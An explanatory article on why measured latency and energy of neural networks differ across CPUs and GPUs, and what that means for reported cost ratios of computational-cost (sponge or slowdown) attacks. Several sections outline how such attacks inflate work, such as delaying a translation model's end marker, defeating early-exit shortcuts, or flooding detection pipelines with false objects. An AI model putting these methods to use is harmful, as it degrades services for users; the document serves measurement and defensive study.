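# Why measured latency and energy of neural networks vary across CPUs and GPUs, and how this affects claims about computational-cost attacks

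## What is a computational-cost attack, and how is its cost expressed?

A computational-cost attack is an input to a neural network, or a change to the network itself, that makes the network use more time, energy or arithmetic than usual to produce an answer. Most research on attacking neural networks concerns attacks that cause wrong answers, such as a slight change to a photograph that makes a classifier mislabel it. A computational-cost attack may leave the answer correct but do harm by delaying it or increasing the resources needed to produce it. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), gives the examples of a car that registers a pedestrian one second late and a battery-powered sensor that runs out of power before its mission ends.

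Research on computational-cost attacks began with *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), which first circulated in 2020. Researchers also use the terms energy-latency attack, sponge attack and slowdown attack, which mean much the same thing. A single input of ordinary size can be enough, whereas a classic denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests. An attacker can also poison the training data or edit the model's stored numbers, and every later input may then require more computation.

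### Counting the work

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by weights set during training, adds up the products and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Inference means running the trained network on an input to get an answer, and one run from the first layer to the last is a forward pass.

Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, so one can measure it by counting those operations. They are called FLOPs, short for floating-point operations, after the usual computer format for numbers with a fractional part. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million weights, so it needs a million multiplications and about as many additions, or about two million FLOPs. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021)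 reports 1.42 billion FLOPs per image for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and 1,040 billion for EfficientNet-L2, one of the most accurate classifiers of 2021.

Operation counts for the same network can differ by a factor of two. Processors often carry out a multiplication and the addition after it as one instruction, and people disagree on whether to count the pair as one operation or two. Hardware makers count two, according to Desislavov and colleagues, while computer-vision papers count one. Desislavov and colleagues count two, and list 7.6 billion FLOPs for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and 15.2 billion for the deeper ResNet-101. Someone who counts one would give 7.6 billion for ResNet-101, so the same figure can describe either network. The choice doesn't affect the ratio between two counts if both follow the same convention. But a researcher who takes the attacked count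 from one tool and the ordinary count from another can get a ratio that is wrong by a factor of two.

FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a processor's speed. A processor rated at 10 trillion FLOP/s would finish the 7.6 billion FLOPs of ResNet-50 in 0.76 milliseconds if it ran at its full rate throughout, which real processors seldom do. Many writers abbreviate the speed as FLOPS, which differs from the count, FLOPs, only in its capital S, and even specialists confuse the two. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025), another survey, defines FLOPs correctly in its table of metrics but soon afterwards expands the same abbreviation as operations per second.

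Two further measures, latency and energy per inference, describe a model running on an actual machine. Latency is the time from submitting an input to receiving the result. If the model runs on a remote server, latency also depends on the network connection and the server's other work, as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out. Energy per inference is the number of joules a device uses to process one input. It equals average power multiplied by time, so a device that draws 200 watts for 10 milliseconds uses 2 joules.

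### CPUs, GPUs and ASICs

A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor in every ordinary computer. It is suited to sequential work. A high-performance CPU typically has 16 to 32 fast cores, according to *The Ecological Footprint of Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2022).

A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of cores, each simpler than a CPU core. Engineers designed it to draw images, but it is best at doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large matrices, which is this kind of work.

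An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is a chip built for one kind of task. Google's TPU, used in data centres, and Apple's Neural Engine, used in smartphones, are ASICs for neural networks. Some ASICs skip work that a general-purpose processor would do, such as multiplications by zero. Shumailov and colleagues, like some later groups, used an ASIC simulator, which estimates the chip's energy use from counts of operations and memory accesses.

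### Three routes to extra work

In many networks, the content of an input doesn't affect the number of FLOPs. *Dynamic Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, calls these networks static because, after training, their sequence of calculations and their weights stay the same for every input. A larger photograph needs more FLOPs than a smaller one, but photographs of a cat and a crowded street need the same number if they have equally many pixels. To increase the FLOPs for one of them without adding pixels, an attacker has to find a part of the system where the amount of work depends on what the picture shows.

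Adaptive networks are designed to do less computation on easy inputs, by skipping blocks of layers or stopping early. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) describes A-ViT, an image model that divides a picture into patches. Each patch has a score that grows from layer to layer, and the model stops processing the patch when its score is high enough. In a picture of a bird against a clear sky, the model stops processing most of the sky after a few layers. An attacker can change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the scores grow slowly, so that the model continues to process most of the patches in the deep layers.

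The cost of running the whole network without shortcuts sets a ceiling on this kind of attack. Suppose the shortcuts save 40% of the FLOPs on an ordinary picture. Then the most that an attacker can do is to multiply the FLOPs by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Researchers often report the share of the saving that an attack undoes, a metric that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues write as

(FLOPs under attack − FLOPs with shortcuts) / (FLOPs without shortcuts − FLOPs with shortcuts).

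An attack that scores the maximum of 100% on this metric multiplies computation by 1.7 in the example, but by 1.25 for a network whose shortcuts save only 20%.

Attacks on language models can instead increase the number of tokens, the words or fragments of words that these models read and write. The number of tokens in a text depends on its spelling as well as its length. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of the 16-character word "Athazagoraphobia", which makes 4 tokens when spelled correctly and 7 with one letter mistyped, while a string of 16 characters that alternates letters with slashes makes 16. An attacker can gain more by lengthening the output, because the model produces one token at a time and runs the network again for each. A translation model keeps writing until it produces an end marker or reaches a configured limit, and a small change to the input can delay the end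 marker for a long time. Extra output also adds work when one network feeds another. If an object detector reports a thousand cars instead of one, a licence-plate reader that processes its output has to run a thousand times.

The third way to add work is to make activations denser, without necessarily changing the number of layers or tokens. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative activation with zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the sum, so hardware that detects the zero can skip the multiplication. The share of activations that are not zero is the activation density. When the density in a layer rises from 0.4 to 0.6, zero-skipping hardware has to perform 50% more multiplications. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, citing earlier work on image classifiers, report that images with flat surfaces or uniform colours produce the highest densities.

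A flat picture requires close to the least computation of any input to A-ViT, because its patches drop out early, but close to the most of any input to a static classifier on a chip that skips zeros. Gu and colleagues note that standard GPU software does not generally skip scattered zeros, so on an ordinary GPU the same classifier performs the same multiplications for every picture. How much computation an input requires therefore depends on both the network and the hardware.

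### One attack, several ratios

Milliseconds and joules from one laboratory mean little to someone with a different machine, so researchers usually divide. The cost ratio is the cost under attack divided by the benign cost, meaning the cost of an ordinary input that serves as the baseline:

cost ratio = cost under attack / benign cost.

For a tampered model, the baseline is the cost of running the same input on the untampered model. A 50% increase in cost is a ratio of 1.5. Gu and colleagues call this ratio an amplification factor and require both costs to come from the same model, hardware, batch size and settings. If an attacker has altered a particular clean input, they divide by the cost of that input. If there is no clean original, they divide by the median cost of a set of comparable benign inputs chosen beforehand. They also ask for the denominator to be reported when it is very small,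 because a huge ratio may be due to a tiny baseline.

The definition doesn't specify which cost to divide, or on which device. Measurements by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) show how much these choices matter. Their tool, NMTSloth, searches for small edits, such as changing "Do you know" to "Do Hello know", that make translation models produce overly long output. In one experiment, they used it to replace a single token in each of 1,000 English sentences, then ran the edited sentences through H-NLP, a public translation model from Helsinki. The percentages below are theirs, and the last column converts them.

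| Quantity | Device | Average increase | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder steps (tokens written) | independent of device | 2,698% | 28.0 |
| Latency | CPU, Intel Xeon E5-2660 v3 | 3,154% | 32.5 |
| Energy | CPU, Intel Xeon E5-2660 v3 | 3,053% | 31.5 |
| Latency | GPU, Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti | 1,954% | 20.5 |
| Energy | GPU, Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti | 1,533% | 16.3 |

The sentences and the model are the same in every row, yet the largest ratio is twice the smallest. The increase in decoder steps understates the slowdown on the CPU and overstates it on the GPU. If the team had measured only energy on the GPU, it would have reported a factor of 16. Since energy is average power multiplied by time, dividing the energy ratio by the latency ratio shows how the attack affected average power, which hardly changed on the CPU and fell by about a fifth on the GPU.

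Both processors were several years old in 2022, but the ratios also differ on newer hardware. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) attacks pipelines of several networks in which an object detector's findings determine what runs next. On an expressway-surveillance pipeline running on one Nvidia RTX 3090 GPU, the attack multiplied FLOPs by 2,407 and latency by 263.

The worse of two attacks on Li and colleagues' traffic-monitoring pipeline depends on whether the measure is FLOPs or latency. Flooding the pipeline with imaginary cars multiplied FLOPs by 983 and latency by 87, while flooding it with imaginary people multiplied FLOPs by 336 and latency by 305. Both attacks produced roughly a thousand false detections per image, so each imaginary car added about 10 billion FLOPs and 4 milliseconds, and each imaginary person added about 3 billion FLOPs and 13 milliseconds. Li and colleagues attribute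 the difference in ranking to the overhead that the CPU incurs each time it starts another small job on the GPU.

Li and colleagues nevertheless take FLOPs as their main measure, on the ground that the count is "device-invariant". So it is. The count comes out the same on every machine that performs the same calculation, and that makes it a good way to compare attacks on the calculation. It does not follow that the delay or the energy is the same, or grows by the same factor. Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues, in *SoK*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, build the point into their definition of the attacker's goal, which is to maximise

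C(N, H, x + δ),

where N is the network, x the original input, δ the small change to it, and H the hardware. Leave out H and the expression can still stand for FLOPs, but no longer for latency or energy.

*CARB* (2026), a framework for predicting the computational cost of image networks, offers some evidence that FLOPs predict energy and latency. Across its test configurations, FLOPs had a correlation of 0.91 with energy and 0.89 with latency. However, changing the number format, which doesn't change the number of operations, altered the same network's energy per operation by a factor of up to 1.37. The correlations also show only that networks with more FLOPs tend to use more energy and take longer to run. They don't show whether a single network slows down in proportion when an attacker makes it do more computation.

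Claims about these attacks often use a cost ratio in one unit on one device as evidence about another unit or another device. For example, a researcher counts FLOPs and concludes that a car will brake late, measures a server's GPU and draws conclusions about phones, or takes joules from an ASIC simulator as evidence about a battery. Gu and colleagues warn that more work does not necessarily bring proportionally more delay, because the time may depend on moving data to and from memory, on the overhead of starting each piece of work, or on how many inputs the device handles together.

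## Why does the same number of FLOPs take different times on different processors?

A processor's FLOP/s rating is its speed when all its arithmetic units are constantly busy, which rarely happens when it runs a neural network. How far the actual speed falls below the rating depends on the processor, the software and the shape of the calculation. Two layers with equal FLOPs can therefore take different times on the same chip, and the same extra FLOPs can slow one chip much more than another.

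### Parallelism

A GPU's cores work in parallel. If a layer has only enough independent multiplications to occupy a quarter of them, a layer four times as large takes about the same time, because the extra work goes to cores that would have been idle. A 16-core CPU has few idle cores, so extra work lengthens its run time sooner. Layers can't run in parallel with each other, because each needs the previous one's output. Doubling the number of layers therefore increases run time on any processor, while widening them may not on a GPU.

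A CPU core can apply one instruction to several numbers at once, but a program benefits only if it uses these parallel instructions. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) describes a computer with two AMD Opteron processors and a peak of 17.6 billion FLOP/s. A program with an uneven mix of additions and multiplications could reach at most 8.8 billion FLOP/s, and one that also made poor use of parallel instructions could reach at most 2.2 billion. The same number of FLOPs could therefore take eight times as long on the same machine because of how the code was written.

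Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, timed layers that they had built to have equal FLOPs. They used convolutional layers, the main component of many image classifiers, which slide small grids of weights, or filters, across an image. The count for such a layer is

FLOPs = 2 × K² × C_in × C_out × W × H,

where K is the width of the filter, W and H are the width and height of the image, and C_in and C_out are the numbers of input and output channels, meaning the values that the network stores for each position in the image. One can enlarge one factor and shrink another so that the count stays the same.

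Asperti and colleagues had done such experiments some years earlier on an Nvidia Quadro T2000, a laptop GPU from 2019 with 1,024 cores. Barba Roque and Cruz repeated them on an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU from 2022 with 16,384 cores, and averaged 2,000 runs of each layer. In one series, they kept the FLOPs roughly constant by widening the filter from 1 to 30 while shrinking the image from 300 × 300 positions to 10 × 10. The time rose approximately with the square of the filter's width. The older GPU had shown the same tendency. A GPU can process the positions of an image independently, but it has to add up the products within a filter, and that sum is harder to spread over many cores.

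### Memory traffic

A processor has to fetch each weight from memory before it can multiply by it. Fetching and multiplying can overlap, so whichever takes longer sets a lower bound on the run time:

time ≥ max(FLOPs / peak FLOP/s, bytes moved / memory bandwidth).

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can move to and from its main memory. The idea dates from the 1980s, according to *Automatic Loop Kernel Analysis and Performance Modeling With Kerncraft* (2015), but Williams and colleagues made it popular under the name "roofline". They draw it as a graph of the highest speed that a calculation can reach:

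attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations per byte moved. Williams and colleagues count only bytes moved to or from main memory, not data the processor finds in its caches, the small, fast memories on the chip. Attainable speed rises with intensity until it reaches the processor's peak, then levels off, so the graph is shaped like a roof. The corner, called the ridge point, is at an intensity equal to peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. Calculations with lower intensity are memory-bound, and those with higher intensity are compute-bound.

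The ridge point differs between chips. When AMD replaced its two-core Opteron X2 with the four-core X4, peak speed rose slightly more than fourfold but memory bandwidth stayed the same, so the ridge point rose from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOPs per byte. By this bound, a calculation with less than one FLOP per byte gained nothing from the new chip's faster arithmetic.

An example with round figures shows how this affects a cost ratio. Suppose a layer takes 4,096 numbers as input, outputs another 4,096, and stores each weight in 16 bits (two bytes). Its 16.8 million weights occupy 33.6 megabytes, and it needs 33.6 million FLOPs per input. Suppose also that the GPU has a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) and a bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second, while the CPU has a peak of 5 TFLOP/s and a bandwidth of 300 gigabytes per second. If the processor handles 64 inputs together, the FLOPs rise 64-fold to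 2.15 billion. The number of bytes it moves hardly rises, because it can read each weight once and use it for all 64 inputs.

| | GPU | CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 1 input | 0.03 µs | 7 µs |
| Memory, 1 input | 11 µs | 112 µs |
| Arithmetic, 64 inputs | 2 µs | 429 µs |
| Memory, 64 inputs | 12 µs | 115 µs |
| Least possible time, 1 input | 11 µs | 112 µs |
| Least possible time, 64 inputs | 12 µs | 429 µs |
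| Ratio of least times | 1.03 | 3.8 |

With one input, both processors spend nearly all their time reading weights. With 64 inputs, the arithmetic intensity is about 62 FLOPs per byte. This is well above the CPU's ridge point of 17, so arithmetic determines the CPU's time, but far below the GPU's ridge point of 333, so memory traffic still determines the GPU's time. The bound on the CPU's time begins to rise at about 17 inputs, and the bound on the GPU's time at about 400.

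The 64 inputs could be requests from 64 users or 64 tokens of one prompt. They can't be 64 tokens of an answer to one user, because a language model generates those one at a time and reads all the weights again for each. Generating 64 tokens therefore takes this layer at least 64 × 11 µs on the GPU and 64 × 112 µs on the CPU, which is 64 times the minimum for one token on either processor. An attacker may add the same number of FLOPs to this layer by lengthening the prompt or the answer, but the effects on latency are very different.

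The bound leaves out delays from inefficient code, so real times are longer. But it can be too high if someone miscounts the bytes. The RTX 4090, for instance, has a 72-megabyte cache, which can hold all the weights in the example. A benchmark that runs this one layer repeatedly might hardly use main memory, while in a complete network the weights of other layers would push these out of the cache between runs.

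*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) tested the bound on four Nvidia GPUs, using language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that wrote one token at a time. With Qwen-2.5-7B and a context of 2,048 tokens, the L4, an inexpensive data-centre GPU, reached about 81% of the speed that its memory bandwidth allows, while the much more powerful H100 reached 27%. The H100's memory is 11 times as fast as the L4's, but the H100 produced a token only 4.3 times as fast (14.8 milliseconds against 64.5), partly because of factors outside the GPU.

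### Fixed costs

When a network runs on a GPU, the CPU still has to start each step by launching a kernel, a small program that the GPU runs on many cores at once. Before each launch, a framework such as PyTorch, the software in which most researchers write their networks, has to determine which kernel to launch and with what data.

In *TaxBreak*, Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) found that an empty kernel took 4.5 to 4.7 microseconds to start on an H100 and an H200. Including the framework's overhead, the CPU spent 13.7 microseconds on each kernel of GPT-2, a small language model. The GPU in the example above could have read and multiplied the entire 4,096 × 4,096 layer in less time.

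The number of kernels can affect latency more than the number of FLOPs. Vellaisamy and colleagues compared two language models that use a similar number of parameters per token, and so do a similar amount of arithmetic. On an H100, Llama-3.2-1B processed a 512-token prompt in 22 milliseconds using 850 kernels, while OLMoE-1B/7B took 260 milliseconds and used 13,741 kernels. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many small sub-networks, and this splits the work into many short kernels.

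Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023) studied this overhead in *The Framework Tax*, before the latest GPUs were released. They timed language and image models on seven Nvidia GPUs from three generations, averaging 100 runs after 10 warm-up runs. They ran the models in PyTorch, which launches each operation as it reaches it, and in TorchScript and ONNX Runtime, which prepare the whole network beforehand. The table gives their latencies for BERT, a widely used text model, in PyTorch on an RTX 8000.

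| Model and input | FLOPs, relative to the first row | Latency |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, one text of 128 tokens | 1 | 13.6 ms |
| BERT, four texts of 128 tokens | 4 | 13.4 ms |
| BERT, one text of 512 tokens | at least 4 | 13.4 ms |
| BERT with layers twice as wide, one text of 128 tokens | about 4 | 13.4 ms |

The GPU finished its kernels faster than the CPU could launch them, so it had time to do four times the arithmetic between launches. An attack that quadrupled the FLOPs by the same means would not have measurably increased latency on this machine.

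Reducing FLOPs could also fail to reduce latency. The Funnel Transformer, a variant of BERT that shortens the text as it goes, needs 42% fewer operations, but Fernandez and colleagues found it slower than BERT because the shortening steps need additional kernels. With a single input, BERT ran more slowly on an A100 than on the older V100, even though the A100's peak speed is 2.75 times as high. Kernel-launch overhead limited BERT's speed on an RTX 3090 but not on a GTX 1080 Ti, the GPU on which Chen, Liu and colleagues tested NMTSloth. Fernandez and colleagues predicted that this overhead would become a bigger problem as GPUs got faster, unless the software improved too.

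Both have happened since. Two remedies are now common. A compiler can merge several operations into one kernel, and CUDA graphs, a feature of Nvidia's software, record a sequence of kernels so that the CPU can start it with a single launch. *Foundry* (2026) describes CUDA graphs as the de facto standard for running language models. Chen used them to test how much of the H100's shortfall came from launching kernels. The graphs cut the time per token from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds on the H100, but only from 64.5 to 62.5 on the L4, where slow memory already left the CPU plenty of time to launch the next kernel.

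Launch overhead accounts for less than a third of the H100's shortfall in Chen's experiment, although Chen attributes the shortfall to it. An H100 needs at least 4.6 milliseconds to read the weights and the stored context. It originally took about 10 milliseconds longer than that, and CUDA graphs removed only 3 of those. Waseem and Hassan (2026), in *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?*, also found a large gap remaining after CUDA graphs were applied. Their H100 took 9.6 milliseconds per token for Llama-2-7B, compared with 3.7 for reading the weights, and compilation reduced the total to 5.7. They point out that many of the model's kernels are short and move little data, so most of the memory bandwidth goes unused while they run. Compilation helps by merging these kernels.

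So better software has removed much of the overhead that Fernandez and colleagues measured, at least for networks that do the same thing every time. A CUDA graph requires data of fixed size and a fixed sequence of steps, as *Hybrid JIT-CUDA Graph Optimization for Low-Latency Large Language Model Inference* (2026) explains. An adaptive network, which decides during the run which blocks to skip, doesn't meet that condition as a whole. Its owner can record a separate graph for each case, but Waseem and Hassan found that four graphs for four levels of skipping, with eight inputs at a time, reserved 11 to 13 gigabytes of memory on top of the model's own 13 to 14, which is more than an RTX 4090 has. They also couldn't compile SmolVLA, a robot-control model, as a whole, because it selects tokens according to the content of the image. Networks whose workload depends on the input are therefore among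 the hardest to free of fixed overhead.

The CPU also affects the latency attributed to a GPU. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran Qwen1.5-MoE, another mixture-of-experts model, on two machines. On the machine with the faster CPU, the GPU ran at a lower clock speed and spent 8% longer on its kernels, but the model finished 13 to 14% sooner. Since PyTorch launches kernels from a single core, a CPU with more cores would not have helped.

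### Tiles, algorithms and number formats

The effects described so far change gradually, or stay constant up to a point. Other effects cause a sudden increase in running time when a layer grows by a single row or column.

GPU software cuts large matrices into blocks of fixed size, called tiles, and gives each group of cores one tile at a time. A nearly empty tile takes about as long as a full one. Asperti and colleagues had timed about 30 evenly spaced sizes in most of their experiments with growing layers, but Barba Roque and Cruz timed every size from 1 to 650. As they widened the image, the time stayed nearly level and then jumped, with the largest jumps at widths of 164, 246, 328 and 492, all multiples of 82. When they added output channels instead, the time jumped sharply at 257, 385 and 513, each one more than a multiple of 128. Layers whose number of output channels was divisible by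 four ran 17 to 20% faster than their neighbours. A layer with 256 channels can therefore be considerably faster than one with 257, although their FLOPs differ by only 0.4%.

Other chips run most efficiently at other sizes. In *ChamNet*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured a small convolution on two phone processors, a Snapdragon 835 CPU and a Hexagon v62 digital signal processor. The Hexagon ran best when the number of channels was a multiple of 32, while the CPU's latencies followed a different pattern. They concluded that FLOPs are generally a useful guide to reducing latency but don't capture such hardware characteristics.

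Because of tiles, a model can also take about as long to run with fewer tokens. Waseem and Hassan removed image tokens from robot-control models and found that this saved little time unless it emptied a whole tile. In some cases the model became slower, probably because the software switched to a different kernel for the new size.

Such switches are common in convolutions, where Nvidia's software chooses among several algorithms according to the size of the layer. Barba Roque and Cruz think this explains some of their oddest results. In the series with growing filters and shrinking images, the time for layers with 150 channels fell from 0.69 to 0.44 milliseconds once the filter was wider than 19. Beyond that width, these layers were faster than layers with 100 channels, which need less than half as many FLOPs. The researchers didn't identify which algorithm ran in each case, so their explanation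 is a plausible guess.

The number format changes the time without changing the operation count. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory traffic needed to read them, and many processors have special units that multiply shorter numbers faster. Whether a model runs faster as a result depends on the chip. Waseem and Hassan found that storing the weights of CogACT, another robot-control model, in 8 bits made it faster on an A10G, a GPU common in cloud services, but slower on an H100. Converting the shorter weights back for the multiplication can take longer than the time saved by reading them.

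On a single GPU, running time depends on which kernels are used. Chen ran Qwen-2.5-7B on an L4 GPU with 16-bit weights, and with weights of about 4 bits using three different software packages. A memory-bound model should run nearly four times as fast with the smaller weights because it has about a quarter of the bytes to read.

| Weights and software | Time per token | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 62.3 ms | 1.0 |
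| 4 bits, bitsandbytes | 59.4 ms | 1.05 |
| 4 bits, AutoAWQ with Marlin kernels | 45.2 ms | 1.4 |
| 4 bits, ExLlamaV2 | 17.4 ms | 3.6 |

The Marlin kernels were written for an earlier generation of GPUs, whereas the ExLlamaV2 kernels suit the L4's generation. Two laboratories using different kernels could run the same model on the same GPU at nominally the same precision and report latencies on benign inputs that differ by a factor of more than three.

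Given so many influences, one might hope to correct the FLOPs with a formula. Asperti and colleagues had proposed one, called α-FLOPs, for convolutional layers:

time = α × FLOPs, with α = ((S_K + β(S − S_K)) / S)^γ.

Here S is the number of positions in the image, S_K equals 1 for the smallest filter and grows slowly with the filter's width, and β and γ are constants fitted to measurements on a particular GPU. Since β is small, α falls as the image grows, which reflects how easily a GPU spreads work over many positions. The formula agreed well with the measurements on the Quadro T2000.

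The formula mostly failed to predict running times on the RTX 4090. Barba Roque and Cruz refitted its constants and compared the predictions with their measurements. In the series where they traded image size against channels, the typical error was between 2 and 13% of the range of measured times. It was around 47% in the series with growing filters and reached 82% in the worst series. Most predictions were too low. The formula has no separate term for the number of channels, which had a large effect on the newer GPU.

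The failure may not be due to the hardware alone. The original publication doesn't specify the framework, its version, the GPU driver or the layers used for the fit. The accompanying code multiplies each prediction by 0.0375 without explanation and leaves out the factor of 2 from the FLOPs formula. Barba Roque and Cruz had to guess at these details, and they acknowledge that a wrong guess could have spoiled the fit. They also can't tell how much of the irregularity is specific to the newer GPU. Asperti and colleagues had already seen some jumps on the older one. They hadn't timed every layer size, which is the only way to see the large differences between layers of almost the same size, so the older GPU may have had those too. Barba Roque and Cruz's RTX 4090 was about 10 times as fast as the Quadro. They suggest that part of the speedup came from TF32, a shortened number format that the older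 GPU lacks, but they didn't run the layers without it.

### From a FLOPs ratio to a latency ratio

A simpler formula shows how fixed costs affect an attack. Suppose that latency consists of a fixed part a, which doesn't depend on the arithmetic, and a part that grows in proportion to the FLOPs:

T = a + bF.

Here F is the number of FLOPs and b is the time that each one adds. Let the attack multiply the FLOPs by r. The latency ratio is then

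(a + brF) / (a + bF) = 1 + (r − 1) × bF / (a + bF).

The last fraction is the share of the benign latency that grows with the FLOPs. Call it the scaling share, s. Then

latency ratio = 1 + s × (FLOPs ratio − 1).

The shortcuts in the adaptive network from the previous section save 40% of the FLOPs, so an attack can multiply the FLOPs by at most 1.7. An attack that reaches this limit multiplies latency by 1.63 on a processor with a scaling share of 0.9, but by only 1.14 on one with a scaling share of 0.2. The fixed part of the latency still matters for much larger attacks, because the baseline includes it. If an attack could multiply the FLOPs by 1,000, latency on the second processor would rise by a factor of about 201. For large attacks, the latency ratio is roughly the scaling share times the FLOPs ratio.

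Removing overhead makes an attack look more severe. CUDA graphs reduce the overhead a, which shortens the benign latency. The attack still adds the same number of milliseconds, so the relative slowdown s rises.

Measurements by Waseem and Hassan support this, though they didn't study attacks. They timed CogACT with all its image tokens, and again with 75% of them removed partway through the network. Dividing the longer time by the shorter gives the slowdown an attacker would cause by making the reduced model keep every token. The extra work is the same in every cell of the table.

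| GPU | Latency ratio in ordinary PyTorch | Latency ratio with CUDA graphs |
|---|---|---|
| A10G (cloud) | 1.57 | 1.98 |
| RTX 4090 (desktop) | 1.11 | 1.40 |
| Jetson Thor (robots) | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| H100 (data centre) | 1.07 | 1.16 |

CUDA graphs reduced the full model's total time on the A10G from 203 to 149 milliseconds, but the extra tokens added 74 milliseconds either way. The percentage slowdown rose only because the baseline was shorter. On the H100, the same tokens added less than 4 milliseconds. A paper could therefore report a slowdown of 7% or 98%, depending on whether it tested only the H100 in ordinary PyTorch or only the A10G with CUDA graphs.

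The direction of such an effect is more dependable than its size. Waseem and Hassan compared 14 cases where a method removed repeated work, for example by dropping tokens, and none changed from a speed-up on one GPU to a slowdown on another. This reversal did occur in 6 of 21 cases where a method replaced the kernels instead. For instance, compiling GR00T, a robot-control model, made it faster on the H100 and slower on the Jetson Thor. If removing work saves time on every platform, adding it back should slow the model down on all of them, but 14 cases on four GPUs are limited evidence.

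The linear formula fails when the GPU's work overlaps with the CPU's, because latency is then closer to the larger of the two times than to their sum. BERT on the RTX 8000 is an example. Its latency stayed at 13.4 milliseconds while the FLOPs quadrupled, which suggests a scaling share of zero, but a large enough attack would still slow it. If the GPU needs 2 milliseconds for a benign input and the CPU needs 13.4, multiplying the FLOPs by 4 doesn't change the latency, but multiplying them by 20 takes the GPU to 40 milliseconds and triples the latency. A scaling share measured where latency is flat would have predicted no slowdown.

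The formula can also fail because b isn't constant. In the layer example, the GPU's time is flat up to about 400 inputs and grows with the FLOPs after that. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured GPT-2 on an H200. For one input, the CPU spent 5.0 milliseconds launching kernels and the GPU spent 1.7 milliseconds running them. If latency is the sum of these times, the scaling share is 0.25, and 16 times the FLOPs should multiply latency by 4.7. With 16 inputs, the CPU took 5.5 milliseconds and the GPU 15.4, so the sum was only 3.1 times as large. The CPU's time was nearly constant, as the formula assumes, but the GPU did 16 times the arithmetic in 9 times the time.

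An attack may increase a as well. If it makes an adaptive network run blocks that it would have skipped, each block needs kernels of its own, and the launch cost grows along with the FLOPs. The same is true of extra output tokens and of extra objects that a second network has to process, as in the attacks by Li, Ji and colleagues. For such attacks, it is better to count the kernels separately:

T = a + cN + bF,

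where N is the number of kernels and c is the time to launch one. Treating all launch time as fixed would underestimate the slowdown.

Finally, tiles and changes of algorithm make latency rise unevenly with FLOPs, so a small attack may cause no delay, or more delay than its FLOPs would suggest. A scaling share therefore applies only to a particular model, machine, set of software, and way of adding work. Two latency measurements are enough to calculate it, but checking whether latency grows linearly with FLOPs requires at least a third, at a FLOPs count between the other two.

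## Why does energy not rise in step with latency?

Because energy is average power multiplied by time, an attack's energy ratio depends on its effect on power as well as on latency:

energy ratio = latency ratio × (average power under attack / benign average power).

Energy and latency rise by the same ratio only if power stays the same. Power often changes, because an input affects how busy the chip is and because chips adjust their own clock speed and voltage.

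### Static and dynamic power

Shumailov and colleagues divide a chip's power into two parts:

E = (static power + dynamic power) × time.

Static power is what the chip draws merely by being switched on. Some current leaks through transistors even when they aren't switching, and static power is this leakage current multiplied by the voltage. Dynamic power goes into charging and discharging the circuits as transistors switch:

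dynamic power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency.

Activity is the share of the circuitry that switches in a clock cycle, capacitance is the charge the circuits hold per volt, and frequency is the number of cycles per second.

An input directly affects activity and time, while the chip's design fixes the capacitance. The chip's control system sets voltage and frequency according to load, power and temperature, so an input can change them only indirectly. Heat also increases leakage. In *Hot Pixels*, Taneja, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran the same loop of additions on several Apple M1 computers. At 3.2 GHz, the CPU drew 13.7 watts at 44 °C in a Mac Mini and 14.6 watts at 67 °C in a MacBook Pro.

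Static power links energy to latency because the chip draws it for as long as a task runs, whatever the chip computes. It was once a small part of total power, but according to Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, it is now comparable to dynamic power in many areas, such as embedded devices with large memories.

Energy can rise while latency stays the same, because energy also depends on how active the hardware is during that time. When Fernandez and colleagues quadrupled BERT's FLOPs without increasing its latency, the extra arithmetic still needed energy. An attack that adds arithmetic in this way could therefore increase energy use without causing any delay.

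The power a busy GPU draws depends on the model it runs. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured 40 generative models on A100 and H100 GPUs. GPUs running the language model Llama 3.1 70B drew far less than their maximum power because their arithmetic units spent much of the time waiting for memory. GPUs running the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium came close to the maximum. Researchers often estimate energy by multiplying running time by the GPU's rated power, but this overstated the energy of one small language model by a factor of 4.1.

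However, a GPU can still draw a lot of power while it waits for memory. Ramkumar, Bharadwaj and Hameed (2026), in *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)*, ran a memory-bound robot-planning model on a T4, a small data-centre GPU. The T4 drew 68 of its rated 70 watts, although their analysis suggests that its arithmetic units were largely idle. Its power limit is a tenth of the H100's, so memory traffic and other overheads may be enough to reach it.

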